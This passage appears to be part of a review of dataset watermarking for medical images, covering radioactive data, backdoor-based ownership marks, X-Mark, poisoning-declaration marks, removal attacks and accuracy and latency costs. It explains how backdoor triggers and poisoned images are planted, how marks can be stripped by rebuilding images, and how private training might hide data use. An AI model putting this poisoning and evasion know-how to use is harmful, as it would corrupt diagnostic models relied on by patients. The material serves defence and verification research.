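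A suspect model trained from scratch has its own set of features, which may be in a different order and on a different scale. Before making the comparison with $u$, the owner therefore runs unmarked images through both networks and finds the linear map that best converts one set of features into the other.

Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The marks changed a typical pixel by about 2 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows the p-values for several networks, by the share of training images that were marked. The distilled copy is a second network that learned only from the outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on marked images.

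| Network | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, centre crops only | 0.22 | 0.02 | 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| ResNet-50 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−51</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−132</sup> |
| VGG-16 | 0.007 | 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−34</sup> |
| Distilled copy | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> |

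The paper's main claim is that marking 1% of the images is enough for a p-value of about 10<sup>−4</sup>, with almost no effect on accuracy. This result comes from a ResNet-18 trained on random crops of each image. With centre crops only, marking 1% gave a p-value of 0.22, which is not statistically significant. An owner who cannot control how others train should therefore mark more than 1%.

The test also needs the model's weights, which a company is unlikely to hand over. With only query access, the owner can check whether the model has a lower loss on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when about 20% or more of the training images were marked. The owner can also train a distilled copy of the model and test the copy's weights, which is more sensitive but requires the company's model to return full confidence scores.

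The choice of marking network also affects how sensitive the test is. When Sablayrolles and colleagues marked photographs of places with a network trained on ImageNet, they needed to mark 10% of the images to get a p-value of 0.0005. A hospital that marks X-rays with a network trained on photographs could face a similar loss of sensitivity. Sablayrolles and colleagues also assumed that the person training the model does not try to find the mark, and they acknowledged that analysing the features would probably reveal the secret direction.

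### Backdoor watermarks

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents a mark for owners who can only query the suspect model. The owner adds a small pattern, such as a line or a cross, to 10% of the images and changes their labels to one target class. A model trained on the dataset learns to associate the pattern with that class. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines the scheme as a procedure for embedding the mark and one for verifying it, both using the same pattern and target label.

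To verify the mark, the owner takes new images from other classes, adds the pattern and counts how many the model puts in the target class. Suppose the model has ten classes, the owner tests 20 marked images, and 12 come back as the target. If an innocent model would pick the target 10% of the time, the probability of 12 or more hits is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{-8},$$

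or about 6 in 100 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a model trained without the dataset would pick the target 10% of the time. If the model only answers "healthy" or "diseased" and that rate is 50%, 12 or more hits would occur by chance in 25% of tests. The owner therefore has to measure how models trained without the dataset respond to the pattern.

Li and colleagues used a more sensitive test for models that output confidence scores. They ran 100 images through the model with and without the pattern and checked whether the pattern raised the average confidence in the target class by more than 0.2. On CIFAR-10 and a 200-class part of ImageNet, the p-values for models trained on marked data ranged from 10<sup>−23</sup> to 10<sup>−181</sup>. The p-value was 1 for models not trained on marked data, and also for marked models tested with the wrong pattern. Marking lowered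 accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

The pattern does not have to work every time for the test to succeed. A condition that Li and colleagues derived implies that, with 100 images and an innocent confidence of at most 10%, a pattern that works just over 38% of the time is enough for a p-value below 0.05. The test is weaker if the model returns only labels, and some p-values on ImageNet were then as high as 0.018.

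Wrong labels are a practical weakness because anyone who reviews the marked images can spot them. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) leaves the labels correct and reports that its marked images survive common data-cleaning programs. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* that a fixed target class also creates a security risk in every model trained on the data, so their method makes the model's errors on marked images unpredictable.

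Yiming Li, lead author on both 2022 papers, told IEEE Spectrum that backdoor marks and the defences against them are "like a cat-and-mouse problem". A developer can clean the data before training, and the owner can respond with a more complex mark. Li also said that the method needs more images than an individual artist usually has.

### X-Mark for chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to mark than photographs. A full-size X-ray often exceeds 2,000 × 2,500 pixels, and fine patterns disappear when a training program shrinks it. Larger patterns survive but are easy to see, because X-rays are grey and look much alike. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) addresses this by training a network to draw a different mark on every X-ray.

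A neural network called a U-Net takes an X-ray and produces a marked version of the same size. It also receives a heat map of the areas that most influence an ordinary diagnostic model, so it places most of the mark in the chest and little in the background. No pixel changes by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. The owner marks only X-rays that already have the target label, which was "No Finding" in the experiments, so every label stays correct.

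Kulkarni and colleagues trained the U-Net to minimise

$$L = L_t + L_{nt} + 10\,L_{\text{LPIPS}} + 3\,L_{\text{Lap}}.$$

Two of the terms use a surrogate, a diagnostic model trained on unmarked X-rays:

- $L_t$ is low when the surrogate no longer recognises a marked "No Finding" X-ray as "No Finding". A model that later trains on such an image gets less help from the anatomy and has more reason to rely on the mark.
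- $L_{nt}$ is low when the surrogate wrongly classifies a marked X-ray that does show disease as "No Finding".
- $L_{\text{LPIPS}}$ estimates how different the marked and original X-rays look to a person.
- $L_{\text{Lap}}$ compares the two at three levels of detail and discourages fine patterns that would vanish when the image shrinks.

They tested the method on CheXpert, which has 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, with a marking rate of 10%. To verify the mark, they ran 100 X-rays through each model with and without the mark and checked whether it raised the average confidence in "No Finding" by more than 0.25.

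| Model and mark | Rise in confidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked X-rays, correct mark | 0.84 | 10<sup>−53</sup> |
| Trained on marked X-rays, different mark | −0.0005 | 1.0 |
| Not trained on marked X-rays | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The mark clearly identified the model that had trained on it, but it also raised the other model's confidence by 0.26, slightly above the margin of 0.25. That increase was not significant with 100 X-rays, but if the average stayed the same, a test with about 5,000 would wrongly conclude that the second model had also trained on the mark. A margin of 0.5 would separate these two models much better, although the mark might have a stronger effect on other models that had not trained on it.

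Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their marks resemble features that any chest X-ray model learns. The training objective makes this likely, because $L_{nt}$ rewards marks that mislead a surrogate trained without marked X-rays. The paper's abstract reports a 12% reduction in the probability of false positives. This appears to be the fall in the innocent model's response, from 0.29 with an earlier method called SSCL-BW to 0.26 with X-Mark, rather than a fall in the number of false accusations.

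The next table compares X-Mark with other marks on the same dataset. The success rate is the share of marked X-rays from other classes that the trained model classified as "No Finding".

| Mark | Diagnostic accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | Not applicable |
| Fixed visible pattern (BadNets) | 80.7% | 100% |
| Faint blended pattern | 83.2% | 97.3% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 82.5% | 16.8% |
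| Untargeted mark | 84.3% | 22.5% |
| SSCL-BW | 82.9% | 100% |
| X-Mark | 84.9% | 100% |

Accuracy was 3 points higher with X-Mark, but there is no obvious reason why marking X-rays should improve diagnosis. The difference more likely comes from variation between training runs or from how the team chose each model's decision threshold, and either could also hide a small loss of accuracy from the marking.

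The success rate stayed at 100% when the team marked only 1% of the X-rays, and also when it limited the pixel changes to 6 brightness levels. It held for all four network designs and was stable for X-rays shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels, but fell at 64 × 64. Neither retraining the last layer on clean X-rays nor pruning, which removes parts of the network, had much effect, even when the team pruned so much that diagnostic accuracy fell. However, some of the success comes from a response that models not trained on the marked X-rays also show. Kulkarni and colleagues explain the high success rates at very low marking rates this way.

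### A mark for unbalanced medical data

Medical datasets often have few classes, some with far fewer images than others. *PRADA* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presented at MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, describes a mark designed for such data. The owner hides faint signals in the images, some much more often than others. A model trained on the dataset memorises the frequent signals better. The owner then tests the model on each signal and calculates the correlation between how often the signal appeared and how accurately the model responds to it.

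For example, suppose the owner uses four signals 200, 100, 50 and 10 times. If the suspect model's accuracy on them is 90%, 75%, 60% and 20%, the accuracies fall in the same order as the owner's secret frequencies. A model that was not trained on the data should show no such relationship. With only four signals, however, the order would match by chance one time in 24, so a real test needs more signals or further evidence.

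Jang and colleagues reported that their method worked on three datasets for classification and one for segmentation, the task of outlining a region of an image. One of the datasets, DermaMNIST, has 4,693 images in its largest class and 80 in its smallest. They also reported that a BadNets mark lowered one model's accuracy on DermaMNIST from 86% to 75%, a much larger drop than it caused on CheXpert.

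One conference reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, partly because it did not convincingly show a low rate of false positives. Jang and colleagues replied that the scores for marked models in their classification tests were more than seven standard deviations above those for unmarked ones, which they took to mean a false positive rate below 0.00003%. That figure assumes the scores follow a normal distribution even far into the tail. Testing many unmarked models would be more convincing.

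They also found the method reliable when the protected dataset made up at least 20% of the training data. X-Mark's 1% is the share of marked images in a dataset that supplied all the training data, so the two figures are not comparable. If a hospital marks 10% of its X-rays and a company trains on the hospital's full set plus nine times as many images from elsewhere, only 1% of the training images are marked.

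### Marks that declare a deliberate change

An owner who publishes "unlearnable" images has poisoned the data on purpose and may want to warn authorised users. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose a watermark for this purpose in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Its detector examines only the images, so it cannot show whether someone trained a model on them.

The owner makes a secret key with one number for each pixel value and nudges some of the values in the direction given by the key. An authorised user multiplies each pixel value by its number in the key and adds up the results. The total is higher for a marked image than for an unmarked one.

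The main theorem gives the number of values the owner must slightly change for the key to work on most images. If a third party adds the mark after the poisoning, this number grows with the square root of the image's size and falls as the permitted change gets larger. If the poisoner adds the mark and the poison together, on separate pixels, the number does not depend on the image's size, but too long a mark leaves too few pixels for the poison to work.

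For a greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the theorem requires about 17,500 marked pixels to cover at least 90% of images if the mark is added after the poison, and about 2,600 if the owner adds both together. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 values, so a mark added after the poison cannot meet the theorem's condition for 90% of images. The experiments on CIFAR-10 nevertheless needed far fewer marked values than the theorem requires. The table shows results for a backdoor called Narcissus, which worked 95.0% of the time without a mark. Detection is the AUROC for telling marked images from unmarked ones.

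| Values marked | Detection, mark added afterwards | Backdoor success | Detection, mark added together | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 92.4% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 9.8% |

Unlearnable images showed the same trade-off. Models trained on them reached 10.8% accuracy when the images had no watermark and 9.4% when 1,000 values were watermarked together with the poisoning. With 2,500 watermarked values, accuracy rose to 88.8%, so the images no longer prevented models from learning.

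The mark depends on the poisoner being honest enough to add it. A hostile one would leave it out, so an image without a mark may still contain poison. An attacker could also alter a few pixels of a marked image without changing the total much. Zhu and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the dataset and adding a keyed authentication code for each image, measures that would reveal the alteration.

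### Removing marks from medical images

In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) ran a series of attacks on PathMNIST, a public set of small tissue images, starting with watermark removal. A detector found between 67% and 100% of the marks before the attack, depending on their type, and at most 0.3% after the images were passed through a neural network that compresses and rebuilds them. JPEG compression was less effective and left up to 25% of the marks detectable.

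The test shows that someone who wants to use marked scans can rebuild them before training. It used ordinary image watermarks rather than marks designed to survive training, so it does not show that X-Mark or radioactive data would fail in the same way. The fine-tuning and pruning tests of X-Mark do not cover rebuilding, because both start after the model has learned the mark.

Wang and Luan then added 50 poisoned images to the training data, copied the resulting model by querying it, and tried to reconstruct training images from the copy. Poisoning lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 85.7%, a surprisingly large drop for an attack meant to affect one chosen image. The copy was under half as accurate as the model it imitated, and a new model trained on the reconstructed images reached only 20.2% accuracy. The experiment shows that an attacker can carry out these attacks in sequence, but not that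 removing the watermarks made the later attacks easier or that the reconstruction revealed a particular patient's image.

### What a detected mark proves

A backdoor watermark works the same way as a backdoor attack, so a hospital that screens incoming data for backdoors may discard another hospital's marked images or raise a false alarm about them.

Detecting a mark also does not show that the rest of the data are intact. Suppose a hospital marks 10% of its X-rays and an attacker later changes the labels on some of the others. A model trained on the altered dataset will still respond to the mark, and the test will correctly show that the hospital's data were used. Radioactive data has the same limitation, even though its marks do not teach the model a wrong answer.

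### Private training may erase the mark

DP-SGD limits how much any one record can change a model, so it may also weaken a dataset watermark, but the privacy guarantee does not ensure this. For 1,000 marked scans and a stated epsilon of 1, the group privacy rule gives an epsilon of 1,000, which is too large to meaningfully limit the watermark's combined effect on the model. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, including a shared mark.

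DP-SGD would probably erase a backdoor watermark on 1% of a dataset, because at an epsilon of 2 it almost eliminated the backdoor that Razmi and colleagues had planted in a similar share of images. A watermark on 10% might survive. Radioactive marks might too, because the images in a class all shift the weights in the same direction, while the noise largely cancels out. These are inferences from related experiments and from how the methods work.

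*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) seems to report the closest experiment. It tested whether owners could still detect that an encoder, a network that turns images into features, had been trained on their dataset when the training used DP-SGD. In one of four cases the p-value rose from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−14</sup>, and in the other three it changed by a factor of ten or less. But epsilon was 50, far too loose to show what happens at 1 or 8, and the method apparently does not use an added watermark. A direct test would be to train models on the same marked scans at several epsilons and compare the p-values.

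If strict private training does erase these marks, a company could train that way to hide its use of a hospital's data, though its model would lose some accuracy. A hospital could also erase its own mark by requiring everyone who receives its scans to train privately. It can avoid this conflict in its own models by marking only the copy it publishes and training privately on the unmarked originals.

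## Watermarks that harm the diagnostic model

Dataset watermarks are designed to change a model, but ordinary watermarks can also change its diagnoses unintentionally. Accuracy losses in published experiments range from zero to 41 percentage points, partly because the watermarks tested differ greatly in strength.

### The 2022 test on CT, MRI and X-rays

*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) reports the largest loss. Its watermark hides a message in an image's moments, which are weighted sums of the pixel values, each with a different pattern of weights. The Krawtchouk moments in this study concentrate on one part of the image, so the user can choose where the mark goes.

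The program hides one bit $b$ in each moment $K$ by rounding it:

$$\tilde K = \text{round}\left(\frac{K - d(b)}{\Delta}\right)\Delta + d(b).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the embedding strength, and $d(1)$ is larger than $d(0)$ by half of $\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 50, $d(0)$ is 10 and $d(1)$ is 35. A moment that carries a 0 must be 10, 60, 110 and so on, and one that carries a 1 must be 35, 85, 135 and so on. A moment of 128 becomes 110 to store a 0 or 135 to store a 1, and the program adjusts the pixels to match. If compression later shifts 135 to 131, the nearest permitted value is still 135, so the watermark reader recovers the 1. The watermark is therefore robust rather than fragile. A higher embedding strength lets it survive more processing but changes the pixels more.

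Apostolidis and Papakostas trained three networks on unmarked scans and tested them on marked ones. The networks were MobileNetV2, a small network designed for mobile devices, and the larger DenseNet169 and DenseNet201. The scans were 2,481 lung CT scans with or without COVID-19, 3,264 brain MRI scans in four tumour categories, and 3,840 chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia or COVID-19. They tried messages of 100 to 1,000 bits, strengths of 50 to 300, and 81 positions in the image. The table shows accuracy at the most harmful position. The weakest mark has 100 bits at a strength of 50, and the strongest has 1,000 bits at a strength of 300.

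| Scans | Network | Unmarked | Weakest mark | Strongest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | MobileNetV2 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 51.6% |
| | DenseNet201 | 96.6% | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| | DenseNet169 | 95.8% | 89.5% | 65.0% |
| MRI | MobileNetV2 | 77.6% | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| | DenseNet201 | 71.3% | 69.8% | 55.0% |
| | DenseNet169 | 69.5% | 67.5% | 48.4% |
| X-rays | MobileNetV2 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| | DenseNet201 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 82.1% |
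| | DenseNet169 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 80.3% |

Accuracy fell most on CT scans, and MobileNetV2 lost the most accuracy on every type of scan under the strongest watermark. Its accuracy of 51.6% on CT is little better than chance when choosing between two diagnoses. The paper's abstract gives a loss of over 50%, but the largest loss in the paper's tables is 40.6 points, which matches the 41% in its conclusion.

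The strongest mark was clearly visible. If the scans measured 224 × 224 pixels and had 256 grey levels, the rounding rule implies a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 26 dB. That is equivalent to changing every pixel by 12 grey levels, though the change is greater in the marked area. The weakest mark would have a PSNR of about 52 dB, similar to a mark in the lowest bit of each pixel. It lowered the diagnostic model's score by at most 2 points on MRI and X-rays, but by 6 to 12 points on CT.

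The CT result needs checking. At a strength of 50, the first 100 bits lowered MobileNetV2's score by 12.2 points, but the next 900 lowered it by only another 3.4. If the mark itself caused the damage, a message ten times as long should have done much more harm. Something else in the marking process, such as a change of file format or brightness scale, may have caused much of the initial loss. Running the scans through the same program without adding a message would show whether it did, but the published tables do not include that control.

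### How an invisible change alters a diagnosis

A classifier turns an image into a score and chooses a diagnosis by whether the score is above or below a threshold. The images that score exactly at the threshold form the model's decision boundary. A small change in the score can move a scan near the boundary across it, and tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

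Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel of a 224 × 224 X-ray by a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. It diagnoses disease if the total is above 0. One X-ray scores 2, which the model converts to 88% confidence in disease. A program then changes every pixel by one grey level. If it chooses at random whether to raise or lower each pixel, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If it lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative weight, the score falls from 2 to about −3, and confidence in disease drops to about 5%.

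Both altered X-rays have a PSNR of 48 dB. PSNR measures the size of the change but not its direction relative to the model's weights. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and texture, and does not depend on the model either.

An ordinary watermark usually falls between these two extremes. Its pattern is not calculated from the model's weights but may partly align with them. Apostolidis and Papakostas made a limited search for a harmful pattern by trying 81 positions and reporting the worst. Marks designed to mislead diagnostic models can do much more damage, and in *Preventing Unauthorized AI Over-Analysis by Medical Image Adversarial Watermarking* (2023) they reduced the models' accuracy to zero.

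The appendix to *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* also shows that SSIM predicts harm poorly. One attack, calculated against a different network, reduced the SSIM of CT scans to 55.7% but left MobileNetV2 98.3% accurate. The weakest watermark reduced SSIM only to 99.2% but accuracy to 80.0%. However, 98.3% is higher than the network's accuracy on unaltered scans, so the two tests may not have used the same images.

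### Fainter marks and the 2026 segmentation study

Other studies found much smaller losses. Mohammed, Awad and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Watermarking on Deep Learning Accuracy*, marked brain tumour and tissue images at a PSNR of 66 to 68 dB, equivalent to changing one pixel in every 60 to 100 by a single grey level. Classification accuracy fell by at most 0.15%. On ordinary photographs, *A Watermarking Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an average loss of 0.63% across three networks. One was MobileNetV2, so that network does not fail with every watermark.

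Segmentation could be more sensitive than classification, because the model has to decide which pixels belong to a tumour or nodule. Zedan, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Nested Attention Network for Robust Medical Image Segmentation Under Digital Watermarking*. They used 4,793 brain MRI images from a collection called BRISC and 14,131 lung CT samples from LIDC-IDRI. They trained five standard networks and one of their own, AGFR-Net, on unmarked images, then hid the same small logo in the test images in three ways:

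- The first method wrote the logo into the lowest bits of pixels along edges, with a PSNR of 60 to 62 dB.
- A wavelet method separated coarse structure from fine detail and added the logo to both, with a PSNR of 47 to 49 dB.
- A hybrid method altered a set of numbers that summarise the finest detail, with a PSNR of 50 to 51 dB.

The wavelet mark harmed every network more than the other marks did. The next table shows its effect on intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one divided by the total area they cover.

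| Network | MRI, unmarked | MRI, marked | CT, unmarked | CT, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 87.41% | 87.18% | 87.89% | 87.28% |
| ResUNet++ | 87.04% | 86.75% | 88.43% | 87.96% |
| SegNet | 85.57% | 85.39% | 86.94% | 86.09% |
| FCDenseNet | 83.53% | 83.23% | 87.21% | 86.45% |
| TernausNet | 86.51% | 86.30% | 87.46% | 87.19% |
| AGFR-Net | 88.88% | 88.49% | 90.75% | 90.49% |

The standard networks lost between 0.18 and 0.85 points. AGFR-Net had the highest scores on marked images, but only because it started with the highest scores on unmarked ones. It did not recover the loss from watermarking, dropping 0.39 points on MRI, more than any standard network, and 0.26 on CT, about the same as TernausNet. Much stronger wavelet marks lowered scores by at most 1.25 points across all the networks.

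These scores probably understate the effect on the tumours. Most are higher than the corresponding Dice scores, which is impossible if both measure overlap for a single region. They probably average the tumour with the background, which is easy to outline. Converting U-Net's Dice scores on MRI gives a loss of about 0.44 points for the tumour alone, which is still small but twice the figure in the table.

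Zedan and colleagues call the losses statistically insignificant. If their test compared only the five training runs for each network, its p-value could not have fallen below 0.0625, however consistent the loss. Performance fell in all 36 comparisons between marked and unmarked images, so a small effect is probably real. The networks also used images shrunk from 256 × 256 to 128 × 128 pixels, which may have weakened the marks. Four of the six authors also worked on the 2024 classification study, so much of the reassuring medical evidence comes from one group.

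### When the mark becomes a shortcut

The studies above added marks only after training. If the training data already contains marks, a model may learn to rely on them as a shortcut, using a feature that happens to accompany the diagnosis instead of signs of disease.

Suppose a cancer centre marks all its scans and a general hospital marks none. Each supplies 1,000 scans, and cancer appears in 80% of the centre's and 10% of the hospital's. A model that diagnoses cancer whenever it finds the mark is right 85% of the time. A test on more scans from the same mixture will also give about 85%, so it won't reveal that the model relies on the mark. If the general hospital then starts marking its scans, the model will diagnose cancer in every patient there and be wrong 90% of the time.

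An experiment on speech shows that this can happen with real watermarks. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) compares two detectors of fake voices, trained in the same way except that one's training data had a watermark on every fake recording and none on the genuine ones. The detector trained with watermarks had an error rate of 0.7% when the fakes carried the mark. On unmarked fakes from two other collections, it did about 9 points worse than the detector trained without them.

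Visible marks have misled medical models too. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a model that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Surgical ink on the skin raised another model's melanoma scores. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), researchers stamped symbols for five diagnoses on chest X-rays. About 81% of the training images had the correct symbols, 9% had the wrong ones and 10% had none. To see which models relied on the symbols, the team tested the models on X-rays where a symbol appeared only if the patient did not have the matching condition. Pretraining on images and text made models less dependent on the symbols.

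A model can also learn to recognise a hospital without any watermark. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that a network identified tissue slides from two suppliers almost perfectly, and suggests that this was partly because of differences in staining. A watermark that only one hospital uses would add another clue. None of these medical experiments used invisible watermarks, so the danger to hospitals is an inference from the speech result and from visible marks. The danger is probably greatest when every scan carries the same logo. A fragile mark with a different code in each scan would be harder to learn, and shrinking the image would usually destroy it.

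Testing at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut because, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns, outside data can contain the same one. Looking for the shortcut itself is a more direct check. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether networks that each respond to one image property can predict the diagnosis. These networks detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A hospital could run the same test with a watermark detector. If the detector predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the mark is a possible shortcut.

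### Ways to avoid the harm

Training on marked images can help a model adapt to the marks, but the evidence is discouraging. *Poster* (2019) reports that visible watermarks on CIFAR-10 training photographs lowered accuracy in every case, though less for larger networks. Apostolidis and Papakostas left training on marked images for future work. Small networks may also benefit least, since *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* found MobileNetV2 exceptionally difficult to protect by training it on deliberately altered skin images. A hospital that trains on marked scans should mark the same share for every diagnosis and every source, or the model may learn to use the marks as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

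Another option is to mark only the parts of a scan that do not matter for the diagnosis. This leaves the areas a doctor needs unaltered, but a network may still use the marked parts. In experiments that covered different parts of medical images, *Mask of Truth* found that networks could rely on areas irrelevant to the disease, most clearly in chest X-rays. In the 2022 CT tests, a weak mark sometimes did the most damage in the bottom right corner, although the difference between positions may have been small.

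Removing a reversible watermark before analysis avoids the problem if the program restores every pixel, because the model then receives the original scan. Zedan and colleagues did not test reversible marks, but after exact recovery the model should perform as it does on unmarked scans. Someone could still forget the step, or the software could restore the image incorrectly. Removing other kinds of mark is less safe, because a program has to guess the original pixels. A neural network easily removed the unprotected marks in the 2023 study of adversarial watermarks, but a restored image that looks right may still differ from the original in ways that affect a diagnosis.

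Digital signatures and zero-watermarks do not change the pixels, so they do not affect an image model's output. A hospital therefore has little reason to accept even a small loss of accuracy from a permanent mark, unless the mark must survive removal of the file header.

If the mark has to stay in the pixels, the hospital can run the same scans through its model with and without the mark and count how many diagnoses change. Comparing overall accuracy can miss these changes, because a mark that corrects ten diagnoses and spoils ten others leaves accuracy unchanged.

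## Time costs in urgent and real-time imaging

Private training and dataset watermarks add no step at diagnosis, so Cuocolo's warning about latency, which Behrends reports, does not apply to them. Image watermarks and digital signatures add work to each scan, but a fast check takes seconds, while a stroke patient typically waits over an hour between the CT scan and surgery to remove a clot. Slow watermarks and votes among many models could cause serious delays.

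### When each defence takes time

| Defence | Before or after diagnosis | During diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Slower training that needs more memory | No extra step |
| Noise on training images | Extra work before or during training | No extra step |
| Dataset watermark | Marking before release, testing suspect models later | No extra step |
| Fragile watermark | Setting up keys | Marking, checking and sometimes removing the mark |
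| Digital signature | Setting up keys | Signing and checking |
| Smoothing by many models | Training every model | Running every model on each scan |

A privately trained model has as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same design, so it takes about as long to analyse a scan. The time may differ very slightly if the developer has to replace batch normalisation, as the Aachen team did, because batch normalisation uses stored averages after training, whereas common replacements calculate new ones for each scan.

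Smoothing takes much longer. RAB typically runs 1,000 models on every image. If each takes a tenth of a second, the vote takes 100 seconds on one processor. With the 10,000 models that Rose and Oprea used for MNIST, it would take almost 17 minutes. PATE avoids this delay because the hospital uses only the student model after training.

### The cost of private training

DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record, which takes much more memory than the single average that ordinary training computes for each batch. In a network the size of the Aachen study's, each gradient takes about 20 MB at four bytes per number, so holding 128 at once takes about 2.5 GB. Processing one record at a time saves memory but loses the speed that graphics processors gain from working on many records together.

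Ziller and colleagues (2021) compared three software libraries for private training. The table shows the time for 25 batches of 32 images and the peak memory for one batch. The team's own library, deepee, processes the records in a batch in parallel. Opacus also processes them together, by storing intermediate results, while Pyvacy processes them one at a time.

| Library | Classification | Memory | Segmentation | Memory |
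|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepee | 38.8 s | 6,366 MiB | 70.9 s | 9,770 MiB |
| Opacus | 16.4 s | 7,014 MiB | 78.5 s | 9,909 MiB |
| Pyvacy | 73.1 s | 2,044 MiB | 97.9 s | 2,085 MiB |

For classification, Pyvacy used less than a third as much memory as Opacus but took 4.5 times as long. At these speeds, one pass through as many images as the Aachen training set would take about 52 minutes with Opacus and almost four hours with Pyvacy. These figures compare libraries for private training, so they don't show how much slower private training is than ordinary training. Opacus could not train one of the segmentation networks because it did not support one of that network's layer types.

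Slower training can delay care indirectly, because a hospital that has to retrain a poisoned model will be without it for longer.

Encrypted computation can be much more demanding still. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) reports that encrypting the updates in federated training increased the computation required by 30% to 1,200%, depending on how the simulated hospitals divided the data.

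### Measured times for watermarks

Mohamed, Samra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced brain image security using a hybrid of lifting wavelet transform*, timed a watermark that hides a logo in the parts of a brain image that a classifier identifies as less important for diagnosis. Lee and Cho (2026), in *PhaseMark*, timed a much faster robust watermark on computer-generated pictures. Zhu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 dataset to time their watermark for declaring deliberate poisoning.

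| Study | Images | Adding the mark | Reading the mark | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | One image, 256 × 256 | 3.2 to 3.4 s | 2.8 to 2.9 s | Intel Core i7, 2.26 GHz, 16 GB memory |
| Lee and Cho | One image, 512 × 512 | 0.14 s | 0.05 s | Not stated |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | About 30 s | About 40 s | One NVIDIA A800, 80 GB |

Mohamed and colleagues ran their program in MATLAB, which is often slower than specialised software. They list times of 0.67 to 0.88 seconds for two rival schemes. A simple fragile watermark only computes a code and writes it into the lowest bits, so it should be faster than a scheme that also runs a classifier and a wavelet transform.

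PhaseMark is fast because it makes the mark in a single calculation. Lee and Cho report that ZoDiac, which searches for a mark by repeated adjustment, takes over seven minutes per image. But PhaseMark is a poor choice for diagnostic scans because it passes each image through a neural network that compresses and rebuilds it. Even without a mark, the rebuilt images had a PSNR of only 36.4 dB, equivalent to an error of about 4 grey levels at every pixel. A mark in the lowest bit of each pixel gives about 51 dB.

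The CIFAR-10 times appear to cover the whole dataset. If so, adding the mark took 0.6 milliseconds for each of the 50,000 training images, and detecting it took 0.8. When Zhu and colleagues added the mark during poisoning, it added 5 to 10 minutes to the 65 to 190 minutes that poisoning alone took. None of this delays a patient's diagnosis, because the owner marks the data before releasing them and the user checks them before training.

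A digital signature should take less time than these image watermarks. A 512 × 512 slice with two bytes per pixel is about 0.5 MB, so a scan of 500 slices is about 262 MB. At an assumed speed of 500 MB a second, a processor would hash the whole scan in about half a second. The program can then combine the hashes and check one signature instead of 500.

### From CT scan to stroke treatment

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, doctors may remove the clot with a thin tube, usually inserted through the groin, in a procedure called thrombectomy. Patients typically have a plain CT scan first, to look for bleeding, and then a CT angiogram, which uses an injected dye to show the arteries. Some hospitals add a perfusion scan, which shows how well blood is reaching the tissue.

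Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested AI alerts with 243 patients at four Houston hospitals. The scanner automatically sent each scan to cloud software, which looked for a blocked large artery and alerted the stroke team by phone. The transfer and analysis together took less than five minutes on average. The team could also view the scans and exchange messages in the same app.

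| Interval (median) | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 min | 28 min |
| Start of CT to thrombectomy | 85 min | 72 min |
| Arrival to thrombectomy | 100 min | 88 min |

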